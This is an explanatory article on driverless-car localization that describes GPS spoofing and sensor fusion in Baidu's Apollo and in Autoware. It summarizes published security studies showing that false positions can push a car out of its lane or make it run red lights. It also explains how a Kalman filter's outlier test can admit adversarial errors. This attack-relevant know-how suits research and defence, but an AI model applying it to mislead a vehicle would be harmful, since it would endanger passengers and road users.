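# GPS Spoofing and Sensor-Fusion Localization in Driverless Cars

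## How does a driverless car know where it is, and what is GPS spoofing?

GPS spoofing is the transmission of false satellite signals that make a receiver compute the wrong position or time. Ships and aircraft already encounter it. Driverless cars also use satellite positioning, along with other sensors, to locate themselves on a stored map, and they steer by the result. For years engineers expected the other sensors to reduce the effect of spoofing, and security researchers have been testing that expectation since 2020.

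Driverless cars now carry large numbers of people. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

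### Level 4 driving

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines them in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by how the human and the machine divide the work. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and supervises. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "you drive, you monitor". A Level 3 system does all the driving but can call on a person to take over. A Level 4 system drives and handles failures without calling on a person, so the person inside is a passenger who may be asleep.

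A Level 4 car operates only within set limits, which the standard terms its operational design domain. A Level 4 taxi, for example, might operate only on certain streets, below a certain speed or in fair weather. Only Level 5 has no such limits, and a Level 5 car would drive anywhere a typically skilled human can.

SAE International illustrates the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 with a faulty brake that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver notices the car leaving its lane and either corrects it or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system has to recognise the deviation, steer back and keep the faulty car going until it reaches a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, preferably out of the way of traffic. An error in the car's computed position can also push it sideways. A Level 2 driver would see the lane line approaching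 and turn the wheel. A Level 4 car has nobody to do that, and its system uses the same incorrect position to judge whether the car is in its lane.

Companies employ people to help the cars remotely, but these people seldom take over the driving. Under the SAE definitions, a remote assistant gives advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, for instance by supplying a new path around unannounced roadworks. The car's own system still does all of the driving.

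### The parts of the driving system

A conventional Level 4 system divides its work among software modules. Localization computes the vehicle's position, heading and speed on the map. Perception detects nearby vehicles, people and obstacles using cameras, laser scanners and other sensors. Prediction estimates where the moving ones will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

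In *Drift with Devil*, a 2020 security study from the University of California, Irvine, Shen, Won and colleagues found this to be the most popular way of dividing up such systems. They mainly studied Apollo, the driving system that the Chinese company Baidu uses in its robotaxi service. Apollo is common in localization research because outsiders can obtain it. In 2020 its localization software was the only production-grade example the researchers could get, and they did not expect other companies to release theirs. As a result, most of the public detail about how a working driverless car finds its position describes Baidu's design.

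That design relies on a high-definition map (HD map), a survey, accurate to centimetres, of lanes, signs, signals and surroundings. The car must locate itself on the map with similar accuracy, because an error that would go unnoticed on a phone map can be as wide as a lane.

### Three sources of position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and the data needed to calculate its own location. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Because the receiver's clock is imperfect, every distance contains the same unknown clock error, and the measurement for satellite *i* is

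ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, x the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error makes a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Timing is everything in this calculation: ten billionths of a second correspond to three metres. GPS is the American system. Europe, Russia and China run others, the collective name is GNSS, and a car's receiver commonly uses several of them together.

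Plain satellite positioning is too coarse for lane-level driving. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), by the Baidu engineers who designed Apollo's localization, puts its accuracy at about 10 metres, roughly three lane widths. The inaccuracy comes from small errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks and from signal delays in the atmosphere. A ground station at a precisely surveyed spot can measure these errors by comparing its known position with what the signals imply. The car applies the station's corrections to its own measurements. In the most precise version, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), the receiver also tracks the phase of the radio wave, whose length is about 19 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal. Once the receiver has worked out how many whole wavelengths to count, it can fix its position to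 within centimetres.

Buildings and trees block some satellite signals and reflect others. A reflected signal takes a longer route, so the receiver computes the wrong distance. The receiver may also lose its count of wavelengths, and its position is then accurate only to within a metre until it recovers the count. In a tunnel there is no signal. Weather has little effect. *LEO-PNT* (2026), from the German car industry's association, VDA, concludes that even corrected satellite positioning cannot guarantee the availability and reliability that safety-critical automated driving requires.

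The inertial measurement unit (IMU) works without any outside reference. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed and its gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds up these measurements from a known starting point to calculate the car's position, a method called dead reckoning. False radio signals cannot mislead an IMU because it doesn't receive radio signals. However, its position estimate drifts as measurement errors build up. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. With an error of only 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is half a metre off after ten seconds and 18 metres off after a minute. An IMU therefore works very well for filling short gaps between other measurements, but it cannot guide a car through a whole journey on its own.

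LiDAR, a scanning laser, measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and how strongly they reflect. LiDAR locator software finds the car's position by matching these scans to a stored map. Baidu's version divides the map into small cells and stores the typical reflection strength and height of the surface in each one. Starting from a rough guess of the position, the locator rotates the new scan to line up with the map, which gives the car's heading. It then slides the scan over nearby positions, scores the fit at each one, and takes the car's position from the best-fitting area. It also uses the spread of the scores to estimate how uncertain that position is. The uncertainty is high when many spots fit about equally well.

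A LiDAR position can be badly wrong even without an attack. Rain, fog and snow degrade the scans, and open highways can offer too few distinctive features for some matching methods. The map can also be out of date, because roads change after the survey. Wan and colleagues drove a route through a district where roads had been repaved since the mapping, and they located the car from LiDAR and IMU alone. When the locator compared only reflection strength, its typical horizontal error was 51 centimetres and its worst was almost 12 metres. They then improved the heading estimate and added a comparison of heights, with the relative weight of height and reflection adapting to the scene. The typical error fell to 6 centimetres and the worst to 32.

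These sources also update at very different rates. In the Apollo release that Shen and colleagues studied, GPS updates once a second, the LiDAR locator five times and the IMU 200 times. These rates are a design choice. Baidu's own earlier paper reported five updates a second for satellite positioning and ten for LiDAR.

Apollo combines all three through multi-sensor fusion, using a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each measurement by its stated uncertainty. LiDAR works best among buildings, where satellite signals are least reliable. In the open, a laser may find little to match, but satellite positioning is at its best. In Baidu's test drives on ordinary roads, adding GPS to LiDAR and IMU cut the typical error from 7.5 to 5.4 centimetres. On roads with poor satellite reception, it brought no gain (7.0 centimetres without GPS, 7.3 with it).

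The two-centimetre average gain understates the benefit of GPS, which helps most on stretches where LiDAR fails. In one of Baidu's examples, an outdated map threw off the LiDAR locator, and satellite positioning kept the fused estimate correct. In another, blocked signals made the satellite position unstable, and LiDAR kept the estimate correct. Removing GPS to prevent spoofing would also remove the correction it provided in the first example.

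### Spoofing and jamming

When satellite navigation signals reach the ground, they are about as faint as the light of a 50-watt bulb seen from 2,000 kilometres away. The specification of the civilian signals is public, which lets any manufacturer build receivers, and most of those signals carry no cryptographic proof of origin, though some newer ones do. *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (Clausnitzer, 2024), a briefing by a US Federal Aviation Administration specialist, describes the consequences for aviation: other transmissions easily overpower the signals, imitating them is easy, and most devices use whatever they receive without checking it.

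Spoofing works by getting the receiver to track false signals in place of the real ones. The receiver then measures false delays, solves the same equations as before and produces a wrong position. The calculation may not reveal the error, and the result can look as precise as a genuine one. Ground-station corrections remove the natural errors of real signals, but they do not establish that the signals at the car's antenna came from satellites.

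Jamming is a cruder kind of interference than spoofing. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) explains that a jammer drowns out the satellite signals, whereas a spoofer fakes them to mislead the receiver. A jammed receiver typically loses its position or reports a poor one. For a driverless car, this is like driving into a tunnel, which designers have to plan for anyway. Baidu's system continues through tunnels using LiDAR and IMU. Spoofing, however, leaves the car with a GPS position that seems normal. According to the FAA's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, the effects of spoofing may begin immediately or after a delay, and can persist after the false transmission has stopped.

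Both kinds of interference have become common in some parts of the world. The air traffic services body CANSO dates a marked rise in disruption to aviation from August 2023, and its *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) notes that civil aircraft are affected without being the direct targets. At sea, ESA cites reports of more than 10,000 ships affected in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the previous quarter, though this figure doesn't separate spoofing from other malicious interference. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. Spoofing therefore happens outside laboratories, but these reports concern ships and aircraft, and are little evidence of how a car with a laser scanner and a detailed map would fare.

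Such a car has two sources that do not rely on satellites. In Apollo, about five LiDAR positions arrive for every GPS position, and if the LiDAR locator is working well, each one pulls the estimate back towards the car's true position. According to UC Irvine's account of Shen and colleagues' work, researchers before 2020 regarded this kind of fusion as a promising defence against spoofing. But designers had built fusion algorithms to cope with accidental errors from noise, bad weather and tall buildings, not errors chosen by an attacker. This left open whether false GPS signals alone could still mislead the car about where it is.

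## How do perception, planning and control depend on position, and how small an error is dangerous?

A wrong position causes harm only when the car acts on it. In a conventional Level 4 car, perception, planning and control all use the localization module's output, and one error affects each of them differently. Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, an open-source driving system, both work this way. Autoware's localization component estimates the car's position, speed and acceleration, and its perception, planning and control components use those estimates.

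Suppose a car is driving in the middle of its lane on a straight local road, but its fused position estimate is half a metre too far to the right. This error affects each module differently, and the most dangerous effect comes last, in the steering.

### Perception

A laser scanner measures where things are relative to the car, so an error in the car's map position doesn't affect its measurements. The error matters when software uses the map to decide which measurements to keep. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, LiDAR obstacle detection begins with a filter that takes the road surfaces and junctions from the HD map and removes background objects outside them. To apply the filter, the software must place each laser point on the map using the car's estimated position. If that estimate is half a metre too far to the right, every point is shifted by the same amount. Points from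 a half-metre strip along the right-hand edge of the road then fall outside the mapped road, while a strip of verge on the left counts as road. The filter could therefore remove some of the points needed to detect a cyclist close to the right-hand kerb, unless the designers have widened the region to allow for such errors.

Autoware's developers have also used the map to filter obstacles and laser points. An older version converted each detected obstacle to map coordinates and deleted those without substantial overlap with the map, as Autoware.Auto's *off_map_obstacles_filter* describes. In version 2.0.0, according to Autoware's *reference implementation*, a filter removes laser points that match the stored point-cloud map, which leaves the points from things that were not there during the survey. If the position is wrong, a wall may no longer match its stored copy and may look like an obstacle,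 or a real obstacle may line up with a mapped surface and be filtered out. The dependence is only partial, because Autoware also builds a grid of free and occupied space using laser points that have not gone through the map filter.

Traffic light recognition depends on position more directly. A camera image can contain several lights, some of them for other lanes or for the next junction, and the software has to pick the one that applies. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, the documentation for version 2.0, describes how the software uses the car's position to look up the next light in the HD map, which stores it as four corner points in three dimensions. The software calculates where those points should appear in the camera image, and searches a larger box around them because the position, the map and the camera calibration all contain small errors. One neural network looks for lights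 in the box and another classifies their colour. If the first finds none, the software marks the light as "unknown". TIER IV's *The traffic_light_map_based_detector Package* describes a similar step in Autoware. The size of the search box depends on calibration and vibration errors that engineers enter as parameters, and when the car has a route, the software looks only at the lights along it.

The larger search box still contains the right light when the position error is small, but a big enough error moves the box off it. The workshop paper *Fooling Perception via Location* reports that false positions made Apollo run red lights or stop at green ones in simulation. Shen (2022), who was also lead author on *Drift with Devil*, describes the tests in a doctoral thesis, *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. The simulated car drove along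 a two-lane road with several junctions, and with correct positions it read every light properly. In one test, the nearest light was red and the next was green. A false position shifted the search box so that it missed the red light and included the green one behind it, and the car drove through the red. In the other test, the nearest light was green, but the shifted box contained no light at all, so the planner stopped the car as a precaution. With the most effective settings, all five runs gave the same result.

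These tests show how strongly traffic-light perception depends on localization, but they don't show that a spoofer could produce the necessary error in a working robotaxi. Shen ran Apollo in a mode that takes its position from GPS alone, with no LiDAR locator to correct it. The thesis lists this as a limitation, along with testing only one driving system and few road layouts.

LiDAR also depends on the car's motion. A spinning laser needs a moment to sweep the full circle, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, give the example of a scanner that turns 20 times a second on a car travelling at 30 metres per second. The car moves 1.5 metres during one sweep, which distorts the scan. Software straightens it by converting every batch of points to a common instant:

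p′ = Tₙ p

where p is a point in the *n*th batch, p′ is the corrected point, and Tₙ is the shift and rotation of the car between that batch and the common instant. The software calculates Tₙ from the car's estimated trajectory.

Li and colleagues added errors to the car's trajectory in recorded drives from Boston and Singapore and measured how well a detector found other cars. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With the correct trajectory, the detector scored 47.4 on the cars easiest to detect. Random position errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres cut the score to 17.0. Errors of up to 10 centimetres calculated to do the most damage cut it to 11.7, and when the researchers also altered the car's rotation, the score fell almost to zero.

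The 10-centimetre result applies only to errors that change during a sweep. The transformation Tₙ depends on the difference between two positions, so a steady half-metre offset in both cancels out. The test conditions also magnified the effect. Because the dataset labelled only two scans a second, the researchers treated each sweep as lasting half a second, ten times its real length. They also edited the recorded trajectories directly instead of spoofing a receiver. In a real car, the IMU supplies most of the information about motion over a twentieth of a second, so a slowly changing GPS error would distort the scans much less than it would displace the car on the map.

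### Planning

The planner combines the position with the map's lanes, signs and stop lines. NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving, says localization can be used to detect where a lane forks or merges, plan lane changes, and work out the path of a lane whose markings are unclear. According to its *Map component design*, Autoware uses its map to plan routes and to predict the paths of pedestrians and other vehicles. An error in the car's own position therefore also shifts where other road users appear on the map. In the example, a vehicle in the middle of the lane to the left appears half a metre closer to the car's own lane, as if it were drifting over.

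Errors along the road matter as well. If the planner takes a stop line from the map and the estimated position is one metre behind the true position, the car stops a metre past the line. At a right-angled turn, an error along the old road becomes a sideways error on the new one. Height matters where one road crosses over another, because a planner that places the car on the wrong level of an interchange will use the wrong lanes.

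The half-metre error has a simpler effect on an ordinary straight road. The planner's path runs down the middle of the lane, and the estimated position is half a metre to its right, so according to the planner's data, the car has strayed and needs to move left.

### Control

The controller carries out that correction. Let *y* be the car's true distance from the lane centre, counted as positive to the left, and *e* the error in the estimate. The controller receives

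ŷ = y + e

and steers until ŷ is zero, which happens when

y = −e

In the example, *e* is −0.5 metres, so the controller steers the centred car half a metre to the left, and it settles at *y* = +0.5 metres. Shen and colleagues base their analysis on this effect, in which a sideways error in the estimate moves the car an equal distance in the opposite direction. Apollo's controller makes corrections 100 times a second, and the better it follows the planned path, the more closely the car's displacement matches the size of the error.

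Afterwards the reported offset is zero, but the car is half a metre off centre for as long as the error in the estimate lasts. A passenger might notice, but the controller has nothing to compare the estimate with, so a faster or more precise controller would make no difference.

The obstacle detector can miss a position error even with a direct view of the road, because it is designed to find things the car could hit. Painted lines, empty lanes and the open air beyond the edge of an embankment are not obstacles. In the high-level driving systems that Shen and colleagues examined, perception handles obstacles, and localization alone is responsible for detecting that the car has left its lane. The detector can therefore report the distance and speed of every nearby vehicle correctly while the car drifts across the line. Cameras that track lane markings could detect the drift if designers used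 them for that purpose.

Good obstacle detection still prevents some crashes. If another car is in the drifting car's path, the drifting car can brake, because an error in its map position doesn't affect the measured distance between them. But it can't brake for a drop that it doesn't register as an obstacle. Braking also doesn't protect it from other drivers. If it stops across the centre line, it blocks oncoming traffic, and Shen and colleagues cite an average reaction time of more than two seconds for human drivers. At 50 kilometres an hour, an oncoming driver covers about 28 metres in two seconds, before touching the brake.

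### How far is too far?

The distance at which a sideways error becomes dangerous depends on the spare room in the lane. Shen and colleagues calculated this distance from US road-design guidelines and the width, including mirrors, of Baidu's reference car, a Lincoln MKZ. In a lane of width L, a centred car of width C has (L − C)/2 of free space on each side, so it touches the lane line after moving that far sideways. If the shoulder has width S, the car leaves the road after moving (L − C)/2 + S. It is entirely in the next lane after moving (L + C)/2.

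Their results are for a car 2.11 metres wide, lanes of 2.7 metres on local roads and 3.6 metres on highways, and shoulders of 0.6 and 1.2 metres.

| Sideways deviation from the lane centre | Local road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| The car touches the lane line | 0.295 m | 0.745 m |
| The car passes the outer edge of the shoulder | 0.895 m | 1.945 m |
| The whole car is in the neighbouring lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m |

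When the car in the example is half a metre off centre, it is about 20 centimetres over the line on the local road but still inside its lane on the highway, with about 25 centimetres to spare.

The bottom row of the table gives the threshold that Shen and colleagues use for driving the wrong way. It requires the whole car to be in the oncoming lane, but a collision does not. If two cars of the same width are centred in their own lanes, the gap between them is L − C, which is 0.59 metres on the local road, a quarter of the tabulated distance. The car in the example would pass an oncoming car with nine centimetres between the mirrors. The thresholds for leaving the road and for driving fully on the wrong side are useful for judging whether an attack has achieved a particular goal, but smaller errors are also dangerous.

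However, the local figures apply to a narrow street. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) notes that 2.7-metre lanes are an exception in the United States, typically found on quiet residential streets. In a 3.3-metre lane, the same car would touch the line at a lateral error of about 0.6 metres instead of 0.295.

Reid and colleagues, engineers at Ford, asked how precisely a car must know its position to be sure of staying in its lane. They required a box drawn around the car to fit inside the lane, including on bends, where a long vehicle takes up more of the lane's width. For the largest ordinary passenger vehicles, 2.1 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, this left 0.72 metres of sideways room on freeways and 0.33 metres on local roads. Part of that room has to cover errors in the car's orientation, since a rotated box takes up more width, so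 the limits for sideways position error were 0.57 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local roads.

The lengthwise limits were 1.40 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local streets. On local streets the sideways limit is the same, because a car making a right-angled turn needs equal accuracy in both directions. Heading could be wrong by at most 1.5 degrees on freeways and half a degree on local streets. An error of half a degree displaces a point 50 metres ahead by 44 centimetres.

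The two studies used different lanes and different reasoning, so the match between 0.295 and 0.29 metres is partly a coincidence. But both estimate the margin on small streets at tens of centimetres, far smaller than the error of ordinary satellite positioning.

Baidu's system is well within this margin most of the time. Its published error of 5.4 centimetres is less than a fifth of the distance to the line on a narrow local road. Shen and colleagues found it to be the lowest error in any fusion-based localization paper at the leading robotics conferences of 2018 and 2019. However, it is a typical error, and it takes an unusually large one to push a car out of its lane. When Baidu drove through the repaved district without GPS, even the improved locator was off by as much as 32 centimetres, which is more than the distance to the line on a narrow local road.

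### Accuracy and integrity

Engineers distinguish between accuracy and integrity. Accuracy describes how large the error usually is, commonly expressed as the limit it stays below 95% of the time. Reid and colleagues set that limit at 20 centimetres sideways on freeways and 10 centimetres on local streets. Integrity concerns the rare large errors that the system fails to flag. A system can be very accurate but have poor integrity if, on one day in a thousand, it is two metres off and gives no warning.

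To measure integrity, a localization system has to output a second number along with the position. This is the protection level, the system's own estimate of the largest error it could currently be making. The designers compare it with the alert limit, the largest error that the car can safely tolerate. Take an alert limit of 0.29 metres:

- If the protection level is 0.40 metres, the system cannot guarantee that the car is in its lane. The position is unavailable for automated driving, even if it happens to be exact.
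- If the protection level is 0.20 metres and the true error is 0.10, everything is working as intended.
- If the protection level is 0.20 metres and the true error is 0.25, the output is misleading, although the car is still within its safe margin.
- If the protection level is 0.20 metres and the true error is 0.50, the output is hazardously misleading. The car is over the line, and nothing in the system's output gives a reason to stop.

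Reid and colleagues derived a limit for this last case from road deaths. The United States had 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2016, and they aimed for the level of commercial aviation, about 0.025. They assumed that one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash and divided the permitted failures equally between the vehicle's hardware and its driving system. They gave localization a tenth of the driving system's share because planning uses the position and control uses the plan, so a localization failure can affect both. The resulting limit is about one localization failure in 100 million hours of driving.

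Aviation and rail already work to comparable failure rates, but they allow much larger position errors. The limit is five metres of height for a fully instrument-guided landing and 2.5 metres for telling one railway track from the next. A driverless car on a local street needs to know its position to within 29 centimetres with similar reliability.

Reid and colleagues derive their accuracy figures from this target by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, one failure in 100 million corresponds to about 5.73 standard deviations, while 95% of errors fall within 1.96. Scaling the 0.29-metre limit down by that ratio gives their 10-centimetre requirement, and scaling 0.57 metres gives the 20-centimetre one. They acknowledge that real localization errors may not follow a bell curve.

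Spoofing breaks the assumption because the attacker chooses the error, so its size doesn't depend on the spread of ordinary noise. An average error of five centimetres over years of test drives doesn't show how large an error an attacker could cause. The protection level may not help either, because the system computes it from the stated uncertainty of its inputs, which spoofing doesn't necessarily increase.

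*ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (Säger, Mänz and Halft, 2026), a review for the European Space Agency, lists integrity and robustness as separate properties. Integrity covers protection levels, fault detection and confidence under normal conditions, while robustness covers jamming, spoofing and other hostile interference. A supplier could therefore meet an integrity target for ordinary faults without showing that its system can withstand spoofing. The review also concludes that vehicles need positioning systems to output confidence, integrity and fallback information as well as a position. Autoware's design requirements similarly include a warning to the error-monitoring system whenever the position estimate is unreliable, though this depends on a test that can detect when it is.

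### Driving without a detailed map

The danger described so far applies to a car that steers by its position on a map, but a car can also steer by what its cameras see. If a camera measures the distance to the lane line on each side and the controller keeps the two distances equal, a wrong map position cannot push the car sideways, because the controller does not use it. Apollo 2.5 used lane lines detected by camera to guide the steering in this way. End-to-end systems go further and replace the separate modules with one neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a network may not need a centimetre-accurate map. If the industry is moving in this direction, localization errors might soon matter much less.

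In 2022 Shen described end-to-end driving as suitable only for demonstrations. Industrial developers preferred separate modules because these are easier to debug and interpret, and engineers can write safety rules into them. Learned driving has advanced a great deal since then, so that judgement may no longer fully hold.

More recent evidence shows that maps and localization are still widely used. Autoware now treats its point-cloud map, which a LiDAR locator matches scans against, as optional, but it still uses a detailed map of lanes and traffic lights for planning, traffic-light detection and prediction. Säger and colleagues screened 331 companies and institutions and found vehicle makers combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors, perception and maps into a single localization function with safety monitoring around it. For example, a driverless truck project by the German manufacturer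 MAN combines perception with satellite-supported localization on motorways. The review was written for a space agency's navigation programme and concentrates on Europe and Canada, which biases it. It is still good evidence that the map-based approach remains in use, but it only weakly indicates how much of the world's driverless traffic uses it.

A car without a detailed map still needs its position to follow a route to the passenger's destination and stay inside its permitted area. These tasks tolerate much larger errors. Reid and colleagues cite earlier work that put the requirement at five metres for identifying the road and 1.5 metres for identifying the lane, compared with 0.1 metres for active control of the vehicle. A false position in such a car would therefore be more likely to cause a wrong turn than a drift across the centre line. This is safer, though a wrong turn can still be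 dangerous if it leads the wrong way down a one-way street or beyond the area where the system can operate.

Mixed designs are harder to judge. In NVIDIA's example of a lane with unclear markings, a car that normally steers by sight might fall back on the map, and would then be as exposed to position errors as any other map-based car. An end-to-end network may also receive the estimated position as one input among many. Engineers can't trace the position's effect on steering from the network's design, as they can in a modular system, so they would have to feed the network wrong positions and measure how far the car moves.

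## How does a Kalman filter combine the sensors, and why was it expected to resist spoofing?

In a modular driving system, a false GPS position must pass through the fusion software, usually a Kalman filter, before it can affect the planner. The filter moves its estimate only part of the way towards each measurement, and an extra test can reject a measurement. Many researchers expected this to stop GPS spoofing. The filter's equations show both the reasons for this expectation and the assumptions behind it.

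### State and covariance

A Kalman filter maintains a state and a covariance matrix. The state, x, is a list of numbers, here the vehicle's position, velocity and attitude (its orientation in three dimensions). The covariance matrix, P, describes how uncertain those numbers are. Each entry on its diagonal is a variance, the square of a standard deviation, so a position variance of 0.0025 m² corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 centimetres.

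The other entries describe how errors are correlated. If the estimated speed is too high, the estimated position soon runs too far ahead, so a position measurement that exposes one error also provides information about the other. In Baidu's design, GPS supplies only three position coordinates, but these entries allow a GPS correction to also adjust the velocity, the attitude and the software's estimate of the IMU's own errors.

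### Prediction from the IMU

Between position measurements, the filter uses the IMU to predict where the car has gone. Shen and colleagues write this step as

xₖ = Fₖ x̂ₖ₋₁

Pₖ = Fₖ P̂ₖ₋₁ Fₖᵀ + Q

The subscript k numbers the steps. A hat marks a value that already includes a measurement, and a value without a hat is a prediction. The matrix Fₖ carries the state forward using the acceleration and rotation from the IMU, and Fₖᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Q is the uncertainty that each step adds to allow for IMU noise and simplifications in the model. Engineers typically set it as a constant when they tune the system.

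Prediction makes the position less certain. Suppose the filter's standard deviation is 5 centimetres for position and 10 centimetres per second for speed, and the two errors are unrelated. If we leave out Q, the position variance after *t* seconds is 0.0025 + 0.01*t*² m². The standard deviation grows to about 11 centimetres after one second and 21 after two. Berkane (2026) explains in *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* that this growth has no limit unless outside measurements correct it.

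### Correction from GPS or LiDAR

When a position arrives from GPS or the LiDAR locator, the filter computes a weight for it and corrects the prediction:

Kₖ = Pₖ Hᵀ (H Pₖ Hᵀ + Rₖ)⁻¹

x̂ₖ = xₖ + Kₖ (zₖ − H xₖ)

P̂ₖ = Pₖ − Kₖ H Pₖ

Here zₖ is the measurement and Rₖ is its stated uncertainty, also a covariance matrix. H picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures, such as the position. The superscript −1 marks a matrix inverse, the counterpart of division. The term zₖ − H xₖ is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The Kalman gain, Kₖ, is the weight given to the measurement.

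For a single number, such as the sideways position, H is 1 and the gain becomes

K = P / (P + R)

With a gain of 0, the filter ignores the measurement, and with a gain of 1, it replaces the prediction with the measurement. The gain is high when the prediction is uncertain or the measurement has a small stated uncertainty.

A short calculation shows where this formula comes from. If the prediction is wrong by *p* and the measurement by *r*, the corrected estimate is wrong by (1 − K)*p* + K*r*. When the two errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the result is

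(1 − K)² P + K² R

This is smallest when K = P/(P + R), where it equals PR/(P + R), which is less than either P or R. Fusion can therefore be more accurate than its best source. For example, two independent positions that each have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres combine into one with a standard deviation of 3.5 centimetres.

### The outlier test

A sensor occasionally produces a wild measurement, and even a small weight on a position 50 metres away would throw the car off its path. Designers therefore usually add an outlier test before the correction. The chi-squared test, one of the most widely used, computes

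χ²ₖ = (zₖ − H xₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (zₖ − H xₖ), where Sₖ = H Pₖ Hᵀ + Rₖ

For a single number, the test computes (z − x)² / (P + R), which is the squared gap between measurement and prediction divided by the variance expected from their combined uncertainties. If the result is above a threshold, the software either discards the measurement or applies only part of the correction.

Shen and colleagues give the usual threshold as 3.841, which is the 5% value for one dimension in statistical tables such as Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square (Table)*. The corresponding value is 5.991 for two coordinates tested together and 7.815 for three. The square root of 3.841 is 1.96, so the one-dimensional test accepts a measurement within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction.

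If all the stated uncertainties are right, one genuine measurement in 20 fails this test. With five LiDAR positions a second, the test would reject a genuine one every four seconds on average, which does little harm because the next arrives a fifth of a second later. A designer could lose fewer genuine measurements by using the 1% value, 6.635, but the test would then accept errors almost a third larger.

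### One reading, two filters

The following textbook illustration uses a single sideways coordinate, and its numbers do not describe any real car. In both cases the GPS has a variance of 0.0025 m² (a standard deviation of 5 centimetres). The cases differ only in how uncertain the filter's own prediction is.

| | Low filter uncertainty | High filter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Filter variance, P | 0.0025 m² | 0.04 m² |
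| Filter standard deviation | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Kalman gain, P/(P + R) | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Largest difference the test admits, √(3.841(P + R)) | 0.14 m | 0.40 m |
| Largest movement from one reading | 0.07 m | 0.38 m |

The last row is the gain multiplied by the largest admitted difference. Suppose one GPS reading places the car 0.30 metres to the left of the prediction. In the low-uncertainty case, the test value is 0.09/0.005 = 18, so the software rejects the reading. In the high-uncertainty case, the test value is 0.09/0.0425, or about 2.1, so the reading passes and moves the estimate by 0.28 metres.

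So when the filter's uncertainty is high, it accepts larger differences and gives them more weight. The two effects multiply, so the largest possible movement is more than five times as big in the second case.

This behaviour is useful when the GPS is right. If the estimate has drifted 30 centimetres during a gap in the measurements, a fixed limit of 14 centimetres would reject the correct GPS position that could repair it. But the test uses only the distance between the reading and the estimate, along with the stated uncertainties, so it gives the same value for a true reading 30 centimetres from a drifted estimate as for a false reading 30 centimetres from a correct one.

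### Apollo's version

Apollo uses an error-state Kalman filter. Its software first computes a nominal position, velocity and attitude from the IMU, and the filter then estimates the errors in them. *Derivations of Error-State Kalman Filter Kinematics* (Hager and Bryne, 2026) describes a cycle in which the filter estimates the error from each measurement, and the software then corrects the nominal state by that amount and resets the error estimate to zero. This mainly helps with orientation, because three-dimensional rotations don't add like ordinary numbers, but very small ones nearly do. The gain and the outlier test work as before.

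In *The Ghost Navigator*, a security study of Apollo and other fusion systems, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe the error state as 15 numbers. Nine are errors in position, velocity and orientation, with three numbers for each. The other six are the constant or slowly changing errors of the accelerometers and gyroscopes. To correct its estimates, the filter uses a position from GPS and a position and heading from the LiDAR locator.

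Everything then depends on the uncertainty, R, that accompanies each measurement. For LiDAR, Wan and colleagues calculate the horizontal part from the spread of the matching scores and use fixed values for height and heading. For GPS, the software finds the position that best fits all the satellite measurements and examines how much they still disagree. The resulting uncertainty, δ, is

δ² = (BᵀWB)⁻¹ · VᵀWV / (n − r)

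where V contains the remaining disagreements, W the weights of the measurements and B the directions to the satellites, while n is the number of measurements and r the number of unknowns. A reflection from a building lengthens some of the measured distances and leaves others alone. The measurements then disagree, δ rises, and the filter gives the GPS position less weight.

That works well for reflections, but δ measures only whether the signals agree with one another. If a set of false signals all fit the same wrong position, the formula does not increase the uncertainty.

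Apollo's filter takes in a position that the GPS receiver has already computed, a design known as loose coupling. A tightly coupled filter takes in the separate satellite measurements and could in principle reject one and keep the rest. Wan and colleagues listed tight coupling as future work.

The design also has to deal with late measurements. Matching a laser scan takes time, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. Baidu's engineers solved this with two filters and a stored record of recent data. One filter updates the current position from the IMU. When a delayed measurement arrives, the other corrects the estimate for the moment of the scan, then replays the stored IMU data up to the present. The first filter then continues from the corrected estimate.

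Baidu's paper gives the filter's equations without an outlier test, but Shen and colleagues report that the released system uses one, a chi-squared test. Baidu distributes this part of Apollo as a compiled program, so outsiders can observe what it does but cannot read its rules directly.

### How common is this design?

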